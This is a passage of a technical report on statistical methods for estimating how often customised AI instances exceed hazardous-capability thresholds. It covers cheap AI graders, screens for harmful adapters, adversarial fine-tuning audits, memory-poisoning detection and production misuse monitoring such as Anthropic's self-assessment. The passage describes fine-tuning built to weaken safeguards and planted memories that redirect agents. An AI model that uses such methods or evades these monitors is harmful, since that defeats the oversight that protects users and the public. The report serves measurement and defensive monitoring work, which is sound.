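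The 90% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. Coverage was slightly below 90% in the simulation that estimated the upper quartile of tree cover, probably because the sample was small for estimating how densely values cluster around the quartile, which the interval requires. The other four simulations estimated regression coefficients. None counted cases of a rare property, and all had at least 1,000 expensive measurements, with chances of selection far above the 1 in 740 for an unflagged instance in the two-wave fleet example. Their good coverage is therefore weak evidence that an interval would be reliable when it depends on one or two exceedances.

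### A limit on what an AI grader can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any correction method could save in principle. They measured the saving by a factor τ. If τ is 2, then 1,000 expensive grades combined with cheap ones are as precise as 2,000 expensive grades alone. They prove that

τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the cheap and the expensive scores. A correlation of 0.5 allows a factor of at most 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 allows 5.3. More cheap scores cannot raise this ceiling, because the expensive sample still has to reveal the cheap grader's errors.

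Under their main theorem, ρ² is at most one half, and τ therefore at most 2, if the cheap grader agrees with the expensive one at least half the time but no more often than the tested model succeeds. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A grader that marks every answer correct would agree with the truth 90% of the time and provide no information. The theorem covers graders that agree no more often than that. The best possible grader with 90% agreement rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, which gives a τ of 1.8.

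This is common for a new model, which may well be better than the model that grades it. It also shows why evaluators should not judge a grader by its agreement rate. Suppose a model is right 94.7% of the time and a grader approves 94.7% of its answers at random. The grader's verdict is correct in 90% of cases and its average score is exactly right, but ρ is zero, so the cheap scores save nothing.

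The proof also requires that both scores be yes or no, that the estimator be unbiased and not model how the scores depend on the question, and that the questions sent to the expensive grader be chosen uniformly at random. If the cheap grader gives probabilities instead, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the tuned difference estimator (PPI++), but not for every unbiased method. If the cheap grader makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

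In their experiments on MMLU, the factor was below 2, often well below, for every pair of models except when the strongest models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the grader on MT-Bench, a test in which experts compare chatbots' answers, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts consistently helped. The factor then slightly exceeded 2 for one model about five percentage points less accurate than the grader but stayed below 2 for the more accurate Claude 3.5.

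The 40% budget on Chatbot Arena corresponds to a factor of 2.5, which does not contradict the theorem. Gemma had trained on Gemini's verdicts for other comparisons, and Dorner and colleagues name a specialised grader with plenty of training data as one way to exceed the limit. Gemma's scores were also probabilities, and the selection was not uniform. The win rate between two strong models is often well below 90%, which makes it easier for a good grader's rate of agreement with the expensive grader to exceed the model's win rate.

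For a rare property, the theorem applies with the two outcomes swapped. The useless grader is then a screen that passes every instance, and the limit of 2 holds if the real screen produces at least as many false alarms as true detections. ρ² is approximately the screen's sensitivity multiplied by the share of flagged instances that actually exceed the threshold. In the example fleet this is 0.67 × 0.10, or about 0.067, which is why testing both strata at the same rate gained so little.

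Choosing flagged instances more often overcomes this limit, and the best split in the example fleet reaches a factor of 2.2. If the screen caught 90% of exceedances and still flagged 20,000 instances, the factor would be about 5, compared with 1.13 for uniform testing. Dorner and colleagues found that dividing cases into strata rarely saved more than a factor of two at the frontier, but they measured the saving against ordinary stratified sampling and worked with common outcomes. Their theorem is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a cheap grader can replace most expert grading of a new model's answers, but a much weaker argument against screening a fleet for rare exceedances.

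### Random samples and curated subsets

Evaluators can also save money by choosing a small set of questions that seem informative. They typically choose the set using a statistical model of how earlier language models performed, and use the same statistical model to predict the full score. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) argues for random samples instead. It cites Zhang et al. (2025), who found that no such method consistently beat the average of a random subset once the tested model was more accurate than the earlier ones. Similarly, if a developer used past results to choose "representative" instances for a fleet survey, the choice could be least reliable after an update that made the base model more capable.

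In deployed systems, selection is often unplanned. People mostly review conversations that someone has complained about or a filter has flagged. To show the effect of such selection, Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a set of conversations in which users rated every response from 1 to 100. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed these samples as if they were random, across 63 categories of conversation and 100 repetitions.

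The average rating was biased, and the bias persisted as the samples grew. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. When the sample was 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample was only 0.029 in magnitude. According to a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, a correlation this small is enough to shift the average by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

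Larger samples make the intervals less trustworthy, because the intervals shrink around the wrong value. If the bias equals one standard error, a nominal 95% interval contains the truth about 83% of the time. With four times as many labels, the standard error halves and coverage falls to 48%. With nine times as many, coverage is 15%. The difference estimator doesn't help, because it estimates the cheap grader's errors from the same biased sample. Weights would have removed the bias in this experiment because the team set the selection rates itself, but a company that reviews complaints doesn't know its selection rates.

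Kawano and colleagues also addressed a problem that a fleet survey would soon meet. A developer may want a separate estimate for each memory design or type of customer, with only a few tests in each group. Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, first calculates a corrected estimate for each group and then pulls it towards a value predicted from all the groups. The group's own estimate receives the weight

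γ = σ² / (σ² + d),

where σ² is the variance of the true group values around the predicted ones and d is the variance of the group's own estimate. If σ is 5 percentage points and the group's standard error is 10, γ is 25/125, so the group's own estimate counts for 20% and the predicted value for 80%.

The team tested this on an automatically graded benchmark and on a deployed agent's traffic, graded by people. In both, smoothed estimates were more accurate than those from each group's own labels, and coverage was close to nominal. The method would work less well if exceedances were rare, because it assumes that each group's estimate follows a bell-shaped curve. Most groups would have no exceedance among their tests, so a simple weighted estimate would be zero, with an estimated variance of zero. The formula would give that zero full weight, so the groups where the developer most needs smoothing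 would get none.

### When to skip the cheap grader

A cheap AI grade is wasted if the item goes to an expert anyway. Suppose an AI grade costs $1 and an expert's costs $5. If 90% of the items still need an expert after the AI grades them, starting with the AI costs an average of $5.50 per item, compared with $5 for using only the expert. In this simplified case, skipping the AI is cheaper whenever more than 80% of the items would need the expert. Ham and colleagues use a more general model, in which an unchecked AI grade provides some evidence and an expert's grade resolves only the uncertainty that remains. In that model, skipping the AI is better if experts are cheap or if the AI's grades are poor predictors of theirs.

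Their policy makes this choice while it tests which of two specified values is the true prevalence. In numerical experiments, it used almost only human grades when these were inexpensive and approached AI-only grading when they were very expensive. It saved the most when human grading costs were between these extremes, up to 36% compared with the cheaper of the two single-grader methods. The saving reached 39% as the team demanded smaller risks of error. These results come from one artificial benchmark case, so they illustrate the pattern better than they predict what a real evaluation would save.

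Ham and colleagues' approach could help a fleet survey answer a narrower question than how prevalent a fault is. Suppose a safety board only needs to decide whether prevalence is 0.1% or 0.5%, with a 5% risk of error either way. Their policy builds on Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the classical method, which updates the evidence after every result and stops when it is strong enough. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, Wald's method would need roughly 1,100 random full tests on average and no screen.

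Their policy also controls the risks of error at any sample size if the evaluator knows how the AI's grades relate to the true ones. That relationship is hard to learn from a pilot sample when exceedances are rare.

### From answers to instances

The units in the AI experiments are answers, comparisons or conversations, and most of the outcomes are common. A property as rare as the one in the example fleet would occur in about three of the 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons. The target error of 0.05 would be useless for such a property, because reporting a prevalence of zero without any tests would be off by only 0.003.

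A cheap grader also has an easier task than a fleet screen. It reads the same answer that the expensive grader will read, whereas a screen has to predict the result of a full test that nobody has run. Telemetry or a statistic from an adapter's weights may be a weak predictor of how an instance would perform after 50 million tokens of effort on a cyber task. Kawano and colleagues mention a method closer to a screen, which predicts whether a model will solve a question from the share of earlier models that solved it. It is closer because the prediction is available before the model attempts the question.

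The experiments apply most directly to the grading inside a full test. If an instance writes plans for a biological task, an AI grader can score all of them and experts can score a random sample. This saves expert time, but the instance still has to be copied and the tasks run. It also introduces a problem that doesn't arise when estimating an average. An instance counts as an exceedance if its score is above a threshold, and a noisy score can fall on the wrong side even if it is unbiased. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and an instance's true rate is 40%. If partial grading gives the score a standard error of 10 points, about one such instance in six would count as an exceedance by chance. If only 0.3% of instances are true exceedances, a modest number of instances just below the threshold could produce more false exceedances than there are real ones. Experts would therefore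 have to grade every plan from any instance whose score is near the threshold.

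## Experiments: how well cheap signals pick out adapted models that have changed

A fleet screen can use an adapter's weights, the customer's training data, a few of the instance's answers, its memory or the requests it receives. Researchers have tried all of these signals, and some separate changed models from unchanged ones well. However, the five studies described here looked for harmful training, harmful answers or bad decisions. None compared its signal with a hazardous-capability test, so they are indirect evidence of how well a screen would find exceedances.

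Several of the studies report an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen changed model scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the screen ranks every pair the wrong way round.

### Adapter weights

A developer that serves adapters already stores their weights, so a screen can read them without running the model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for a small Llama model and looked for traces of their training. Ten had ordinary training on good answers. Fourteen had preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, but with the preferences reversed, so that eight learned to favour the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. Another ten came from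 steering, which calculates the weight changes directly instead of training them. The remaining four were left over from a pilot.

For each layer, Paul multiplied the adapter's matrices B and A to get the change in the base model's weights. A singular value decomposition then split this change into separate directions and gave the strength of each. A simple classifier used the overall size of the change, how evenly its strength was spread across those directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of the average healthy adapter. It correctly sorted all 11 held-out adapters into healthy and changed.

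Direction was by far the most informative feature. In the pilot, the size and spread of the harmful adapters' changes had come within 4% of the average for healthy adapters after 600 training steps, when the two groups' behaviour differed most. A developer who flagged only adapters with unusually large changes would have missed the harmful ones.

The perfect score is weak evidence that the classifier would work on a fleet. The test included at most five healthy adapters, too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 45%. All the healthy adapters were also trained differently from the changed ones, so the classifier may have detected the training method instead of the harm. The two sets with reversed preferences allow a fairer comparison because they differed only in their data. The classifier separated these perfectly too, but on only five test adapters.

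Paul trained the classifier on preference-trained adapters and applied it to the steered ones. The classifier rated every steered adapter as less changed than every preference-trained one, which gives an AUC of 0. The steered adapters could not produce coherent text, so a flaw in how they were made may explain the reversal. Paul still recommends calibrating separately for each training method.

In a larger study, *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) aimed to identify image-generator adapters trained on child sexual abuse material without generating such material, which would be illegal. Their method feeds random noise to the adapted model, records the activity of chosen internal layers over 30 processing steps, and averages the records into a compact profile. A linear classifier then sorts the profiles. Authorised organisations held the harmful adapters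 throughout.

The team had 18, 34 and 74 harmful adapters for its three base models, and took the comparison adapters from CivitAI, a public sharing site. The classifier found every harmful adapter. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary adapters for two base models and 4.2% for the third. It also flagged about 2% to 4% of adapters made for adult content, some of which may have been harmful.

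Finding 18 out of 18 is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 85%. The harmful and harmless adapters also came from different sources, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the sources apart.

Suriyakumar and colleagues checked for shortcuts of this kind in other experiments. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult content, with randomly chosen settings. For two of the three base models, a classifier using the raw weights could distinguish adapters trained on different ordinary datasets, so it was detecting differences between datasets as well as content. The classifier based on internal responses was close to chance at this but still separated ordinary from adult content.

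Among CivitAI adapters, the raw-weight classifier relied partly on the size of the weight changes, because people who make adult adapters tend to use different training settings. Without size information, its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while the internal-response classifier's AUC did not fall. A fleet screen could have the same flaw if, for example, most biotechnology customers used larger adapters than other customers.

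### Training data and short probes

A developer that sells fine-tuning also has the customer's training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave the training data to an auditing agent, a language model that uses tools to investigate another model. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could also question the model before and after fine-tuning and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

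The team audited 13 fine-tuned GPT models. Eight had training designed to weaken their safeguards. The training examples looked harmless individually, and basic content filters did not detect them. The other five models had benign training, such as on protein data or texts in Kashmiri. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in total.

| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
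|---|---|
| Its own questions to the models | 1.4% |
| The fixed benchmark | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and its own questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, its own questions and a benchmark adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and a program for running code | 56.2% |
| Training data and questions, with ten audits followed by a final review | 50.7% |

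Questions and fixed benchmarks did poorly on their own because many of the harmful models misbehaved only on requests that resembled their training. The agent had to read the training data to know what to ask. A standard short test for every instance in a fleet could therefore miss much of what a test adapted to each instance would find.

The 1% false-positive rate comes from one false positive in 100 audits. The true rate could be as high as 4.7% even if those audits were independent. They were repeated audits of only five models, so the uncertainty is greater. Detection with all tools drops from 56.2% to 6.2% if the threshold allows no false positives. Some high scores for benign models were also reasonable. The model trained on Kashmiri, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

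The version with training data and questions takes several minutes and costs about $1 per audit, so the ten-audit version must cost more than $10. Egler and colleagues do not give a price for the version with all tools, but say that extra tools make an audit longer and more expensive.

### Memory contents and requests

An instance with a memory but no adapter has the same weights as the base model, so a screen that checks only weights or training data cannot detect any change in it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each memory an agent retrieves, just before the agent acts on it.

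To train their screen, the researchers stopped an agent before an action and rewrote one retrieved memory to remove anything that might be harmful. They then let the agent finish the task with each version of the memory. A memory counted as causing drift if rewriting it changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or rescued a failed task. They repeated each comparison three times and took the majority result. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict these results from the information available to the agent before it acted. A developer could build a fleet screen in a similar way, by using full-test results to train a predictor that takes less compute to run than the full tests.

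On three memory-poisoning benchmarks, with three agents, the screen detected 48% to 73% of the memories that caused drift, at a false-positive rate of 10%. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples in its prompt, detected 33% to 56% at the same false-positive rate.

These figures are for single memories, but a fleet survey needs one score per instance. A developer could flag an instance whenever any of its memories is flagged. If an instance has 40 harmless memories and errors are independent, a 10% false-positive rate per memory would then give it a 98% chance of being flagged. Reducing that chance to 2% would require a rate of about 0.05% per memory. An average score or a count of flagged memories might work better, but Pan and colleagues did not test either for this purpose.

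The screen also depends on having a record of the task so far. When the team withheld that record on one benchmark, average precision (a summary of how many flagged memories cause drift) fell from 0.61 to 0.47. A developer who scanned stored memories overnight, with no task under way, would therefore probably get weaker results. Because the screen changes one memory at a time, it can also miss the combined effect of several. This is a serious gap for a fleet, since experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that accumulating memories in itself makes agents less safe.

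Of the five screens, the one that takes the least compute examines the user's requests. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool for coding assistants that compares each request with about 60 sentences describing good and bad working habits. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the request's average similarity to the three closest sentences about good habits minus its average similarity to the three closest about bad habits.

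Wang reports an AUC of 0.92 on 100 invented requests, half of them examples of bad practice. This figure is too high, because he had added ten sentences based on requests that an earlier version, with an AUC of 0.84, misclassified. The abstract gives 0.83 for requests from real sessions, but the section on that test contains no results, which Wang says will come later. In a fleet survey, the score would reflect the customer at least as much as the instance, since it is based on what the customer asks.

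### The five screens compared

| Study | Signal | Cost | Models tested | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Resemblance to a real fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Size, spread and direction of weight changes | Calculations on the adapter; the model does not run | Llama 3.2 3B with 38 adapters, 11 of them in the test | 100% | 0% | Low; all adapters made for the study |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Internal responses to random noise | 120 to 15,360 processing steps per adapter | Three image generators with many adapters | 100% | Under 1% to 4.2% for ordinary adapters | Partial; harmless adapters came from the public |
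| Egler and colleagues | Training data and answers | About $1 per audit for the basic version | 13 fine-tuned GPT models | 20% (basic), 56% (all tools) | 1% | Low; most of the models were harmful |
| Pan and colleagues | Retrieved memories and the task so far | About 0.3 seconds per task for scoring | Agents based on Gemma 4 12B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna | 48% to 73% of memories | 10% of memories | Low; benchmarks of planted memories, though few memories caused drift |
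| Wang | User requests | 0.16 seconds per request on an ordinary processor | 100 invented requests | Not given; overall accuracy 84% | Not given | Low; half the requests were bad |

Most of these studies compared models or texts that someone had deliberately made harmful with clearly harmless ones. A real fleet would contain many instances in between, including some that changed slowly through ordinary use, and these are probably harder to classify. Suriyakumar and colleagues came closest to realistic conditions, because their harmless adapters had many different makers and training settings. But those adapters were for image generators, which differ greatly from language models with tools and memory.

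### Changed disposition and greater capability

Most of these signals reflect an instance's disposition (what it tends to do with a request), while a full test measures its capability, which can change independently of disposition.

Paul's results show that even a good signal of change may be only loosely tied to one kind of behaviour. The adapters trained to favour harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Those trained to favour unhelpful answers complied with only 15.3%, yet the classifier rated them as changed too. Across 24 adapters, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, but mostly because the healthy and changed adapters form two separate clusters. None of these measurements indicates whether an adapter taught the model anything dangerous.

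Suppose a base model solves 30% of the tasks in a biology test once evaluators have overcome its refusals, and the capability threshold is 40%. An adapter that only weakens refusals makes the instance much more compliant in everyday use, and a good screen for disposition would flag it. The instance would still score 30% on the full test, so it would not count as an exceedance.

Suppose a research company trains an adapter on its laboratory protocols, or an instance's memory fills with notes on which experiments worked. The instance might solve 45% of the tasks, exceeding the threshold. It could still refuse every harmful request and do ordinary work carefully, so a screen for bad behaviour would have nothing to detect. Anthropic's RNA experiment is weak evidence that memory can help in this way. A new tool can also make an instance more capable without changing what it refuses or how carefully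 it works.

How much this matters for the survey depends on how often capability and disposition change together. Suppose that a screen flags 90% of instances whose disposition has changed and 2% of all others, and that harmless instances rarely change disposition. If every exceedance came with a changed disposition, the best division of tests would reduce the variance by 80%, compared with the same number of random tests. If only 30% did, the screen's sensitivity to exceedances would be

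0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 2% = 28%,

and the variance would fall by only 17%. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the screen would flag exceedances no more often than other instances, and using it would save nothing.

Disposition still matters for safety. A customer who removes a model's safeguards gains access to hazardous capabilities that the base model already had, which is the danger Egler and colleagues set out to detect. A developer could study this by measuring, as a second outcome in the survey, how much harmful help a determined customer can get with the instance's normal safeguards in place. This outcome would need its own test and estimate, because an instance could fail one test and pass the other.

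A screen for capability should look for new knowledge and tools as well as bad behaviour. Suriyakumar and colleagues' method partly does this, because it detects training on a particular kind of content regardless of how the model behaves. A similar classifier might detect adapters trained on virology or on the analysis of software weaknesses. An auditing agent could ask difficult technical questions instead of harmful ones, and look for the same subjects in training data and memory. The list of an instance's tools is exact and takes almost no effort to read. None of the five studies tested these proposals against a full test. These screens would flag many legitimate laboratories and security companies, but these false alarms do less harm in a survey than in a system that blocks customers automatically.

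### From a test set to a rare property

Precision is the share of flagged instances that really exceed the threshold. It depends on prevalence as well as on the screen. If p is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)].

In the best single-agent version of Egler and colleagues' test, the agent flagged 90 audits of harmful models and one audit of a benign model, a precision of 99%. But harmful models made up 62% of the audits. The next table applies the same sensitivity of 56.2% and false-positive rate of 1% to a fleet of one million. This generously assumes that the agent would detect exceedances as well as it detected harmful training.

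| Prevalence | Exceedances in the fleet | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 5,620 | 9,900 | 36% |
| 0.298% (the example fleet) | 2,980 | 1,675 | 9,970 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 56 | 9,999 | 0.6% |

False alarms barely change from row to row because nearly all instances are harmless in every row, while true detections fall in proportion to prevalence. In the example fleet, evaluators would need about seven full tests of flagged instances to find one exceedance, or $3,500 at $500 a test. At a prevalence of 0.01% they would need about 180 tests, or $89,000.

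A small error in the false-positive rate also greatly changes precision. If the rate were 4.7%, which is consistent with the 100 benign audits, precision in the example fleet would be 3.5% instead of 14%.

The benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used show the same effect with less extrapolation, because only 2.7% to 10.6% of the memories in them caused drift. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the sensitivities on these benchmarks imply a precision of 12% to 46%, depending on the benchmark and the agent. AUC can look good despite this low precision because it does not depend on prevalence. On the hardest benchmark, AUC was 0.77 to 0.83, but average precision was only 0.21 to 0.24.

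A screen with low precision can still improve an estimate. With a sensitivity of 56.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the best division of full tests would reduce the variance by 46%, even though six in seven flagged instances in the example fleet would be harmless. But the $1 version of the audit detects only 20.3% of harmful models and would reduce the variance by 13%.

That is equivalent to adding about 300 full tests to the 2,000. Auditing a million instances would therefore save money only if each audit cost less than about 15 cents, assuming $500 per full test, or $1.05 at the earlier estimate of $3,550. The $1 audit is too expensive in the first case and roughly breaks even in the second. It would be easier to justify for the fine-tuned instances alone, since $1 is less than 1% of the $120 average cost of a fine-tuning job in the study. Instances without an adapter could get a cheaper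 screen based on memory or tools.

### Recalibrating the screen

A score that works today may mean something else after a few months. Pan and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the three benchmarks on which they tried to protect agents, and the highest was almost three times the lowest. Suriyakumar and colleagues read different internal layers in each base model. Detection also varied with the auditing agent. With training data and questions, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 20.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 16.6% with OpenAI's o3.

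Each of these differences could arise within one fleet over time. A new base model changes the internal responses and requires customers to retrain their adapters, which may alter what a healthy adapter looks like. Customers may adopt a training method that was not covered when the screen was built. If a memory score rises with the amount of stored text, the share of flagged instances will grow every month even if nothing dangerous happens.

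An outdated screen leaves the weighted estimate unbiased but less precise, and it finds fewer dangerous instances. The full tests show how much the screen has deteriorated. In the example survey, 33 of the 325 flagged instances tested exceeded the threshold, a precision of about 10% (95% interval roughly 7% to 13%). If an update made the screen useless, so that it flagged 20,000 instances at random, the next 325 tests of flagged instances would find about one above the threshold on average, a drop the developer would notice at once.

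Sensitivity is much harder to track because its estimate depends on how many exceedances are found in the unflagged stratum. The example survey found two there, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 63%, close to the true 67%. With the same results in the flagged stratum, the estimate would have been 78% if the survey had found one and 46% if it had found four.

Suppose a new memory design adds 1,000 exceedances that the screen cannot detect, doubling the number in the unflagged stratum. Results from the flagged stratum would not change. Evaluators would find an average of 3.4 exceedances among the 1,675 unflagged instances tested, up from 1.7. If the developer raised an alarm at five or more, about 3% of surveys would trigger it by chance when nothing had changed, and only a quarter would trigger it after the doubling. Combining several rounds would improve the odds of detection, but only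 if the fleet stayed similar for that long.

A developer could also retrain the screen after each survey by refitting the relationship between the tested instances' screening scores and their full-test results. Waiting until the next survey to use the new fit keeps the difference estimator unbiased.

A survey like the one in the example yields about 35 exceedances, which may be enough to train a simple screen. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained their screen with between 18 and 74 harmful adapters in total, and it worked because each adapter had a compact profile. With the same few examples, the classifier that used raw weights reached AUCs of only 0.68 to 0.87 at separating harmful adapters from the others.

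The old screen had already flagged 33 of these 35 examples, so a new screen trained on the unweighted results would learn mainly to repeat the old one's choices. Weighting corrects this on average, but the two unflagged exceedances then make up more than a third of the weighted total, and the new screen may learn features they have only by chance. A developer can reduce that risk by fitting only a few parameters, or by including results from earlier surveys, though these describe an older fleet.

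Instances unlike any in the earlier surveys need separate treatment. Paul suggests a detector for each known training method and a general alarm for unfamiliar methods. In a two-phase survey, the developer could put the unfamiliar instances in their own stratum, whatever their screen scores, and test a larger share of them until there are enough results to calibrate the screen for that group.

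## Observation: screening and sampling in systems now running

Several companies already run parts of a two-phase design, though they apply it to posts, conversations and agent sessions instead of personalised instances. Their systems differ mainly in how they treat cases that pass the screen. A company can estimate how much the screen misses if each of those cases has a known chance of a full examination, but not if reviewers see only flagged cases.

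### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates what share of each day's views went to posts that break a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has produced these estimates daily for over a year.

The models that help Pinterest enforce its rules give posts a risk score, and this score serves as the screen. New posts without a score can receive the day's median. The system then gives each post a sampling weight,

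wⱼ = Cⱼ × (sⱼ + ε),

where Cⱼ is the number of views that day, sⱼ is the risk score and ε is a small positive number. The chance of selection on any one draw, pⱼ, is the post's weight divided by the total weight of all posts. Of two posts with 10,000 views each, one with a score of 0.5 is about 50 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.01. Because of ε, even a post with a score of almost zero has some chance.

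To draw the sample, the software generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, calculates −log(U)/wⱼ, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. This method takes one pass through the day's records, so it could also suit a fleet in which new instances keep appearing.

A language model labels the selected posts. If Yⱼ is 1 for a post that breaks the policy and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

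Σ (CⱼYⱼ / pⱼ) ÷ Σ (Cⱼ / pⱼ), with both sums over the selected posts.

This is a ratio of two weighted totals. Since pⱼ is proportional to Cⱼ(sⱼ + ε), the views cancel, and each selected post counts in inverse proportion to its risk score. Suppose a sample contains 100 posts with a score of 0.5, of which 20 break the policy, and 900 posts with a score of 0.05, of which one does. Ignoring the tiny ε, each post in the first group has a weight of 2 and each post in the second has a weight of 20. The estimate is (20 × 2 + 1 × 20) / (100 × 2 + 900 × 20), or 0.33%, whereas the raw share of violating posts in the sample is 2.1%.

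In production, samples drawn using the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples drawn by views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so Dobi and colleagues used an artificial population of 300,000 items to show the effect on precision. With 10,000 labels, using the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower, the same gain as collecting 3.4 times as many labels. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because the few violating items with low scores then had very large weights. The example fleet showed the same problem when 1,800 of its 2,000 tests went to the flagged stratum.

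The team also made the artificial score less accurate to imitate an outdated screen. Moderate deterioration widened the interval by 27% and severe deterioration by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the prevalence. This agrees with the theory that a worse screen makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

### What makes daily measurement affordable

Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each of three policies the paper describes. With these samples it can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's prevalence from one week to the next. By the paper's formula, this corresponds to a margin of error for a single day of about 6.5% to 8.5% of the measured level. The margin in the example fleet survey is 54%. Reducing it to 6.5% would take about 108,000 full tests, which would cost $54 million at $500 each. Part of the difference may be because Pinterest's violations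 are more common than exceedances in the example.

The price of the expensive measurement matters at least as much. Labelling a post with one image takes about 3,500 tokens, whereas the cyber tests described earlier could use up to 17.75 billion tokens per instance, about five million times as many. Dobi and colleagues say that replacing human reviewers with a language model cut the cost of labels by about 95%, but a fleet developer has no comparable substitute for a full test.

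The AI labels bring their own errors. If the labeller detects a share r of violating posts and wrongly marks a share f of the others, the measured prevalence is

rθ + f(1 − θ),

where θ is the true prevalence. With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, the measured figure is 0.19%, nearly twice the truth. An analyst who knows both error rates can recover the true figure by subtracting f from the measured prevalence and dividing by r − f, a correction that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978.

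Pinterest estimates the labeller's error rates by having people review a random part of each day's sample. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure, and applies the correction when the false-positive rate f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. For a policy with a measured prevalence of 0.1%, the limit on f is 0.01%. To be 95% confident that f is below that limit, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 harmless posts without finding one false alarm. Dobi and colleagues add that disagreements over borderline posts and shifts in topic often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, in which case a larger sample would help little.

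### Meta's published ranges

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also estimates the share of views that go to violating content, but people label its samples. For some types of violation, it samples more heavily where violations are more likely, for example in Groups rather than the main feed. Two people may review the same item, and a third settles any disagreement.

Meta publishes a 95% range, such as 0.18% to 0.20% of views, and gives only an upper limit for very rare violations. A limit of 0.04%, one of its examples, would require about 7,500 randomly chosen views with no violations. The same limit for a fleet would require about 7,500 full tests with no exceedances, which would cost $3.75 million at $500 per test.

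The measurement covers parts of the two services that account for more than 90% of views. It leaves out private messages, so they have no chance of being selected. Meta also does not sample every remaining part for every type of violation.

Counting views assumes that harm grows with the size of the audience, which is reasonable for a public post. But one person with a dangerous assistant could do great harm without anyone else using it, so a fleet survey should count every instance equally, at least for its main estimate. Meta comes closer to this with fake accounts. It samples active accounts and estimates what share are fake, regardless of how many people see them.

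### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a screen that runs on conversations with its Claude models. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how high a priority it should have for human review and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

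According to Business Today, the system has run since June and covers a large part of Claude's traffic. Users don't see the assessments, and a flag leads to later review instead of blocking the conversation. The screen needs little extra computation because it uses intermediate calculations the model has already made while processing the conversation. The Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026) puts the addition at less than 2%.

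On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, and would equal sensitivity to true harm only if that system made no mistakes.

Suppose a set of conversations contains 1,000 harmful ones. The classifier flags 700 of them along with 300 harmless ones, and self-assessment repeats 780 of those 1,000 flags. This 78% agreement is compatible with a true sensitivity for self-assessment as low as 48% or as high as 100%. At worst, self-assessment repeats all 300 false alarms, detects 480 of the harmful conversations that the classifier flagged, and detects none of the 300 that the classifier missed. At best, it detects all 1,000 harmful conversations.

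Some of the apparent false positives may also be real misuse, for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. To learn how common this is, Anthropic could have experts read a random sample from each combination of verdicts, including conversations that both systems passed. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company itself recommends checking AI graders against human experts and stating the statistical uncertainty.

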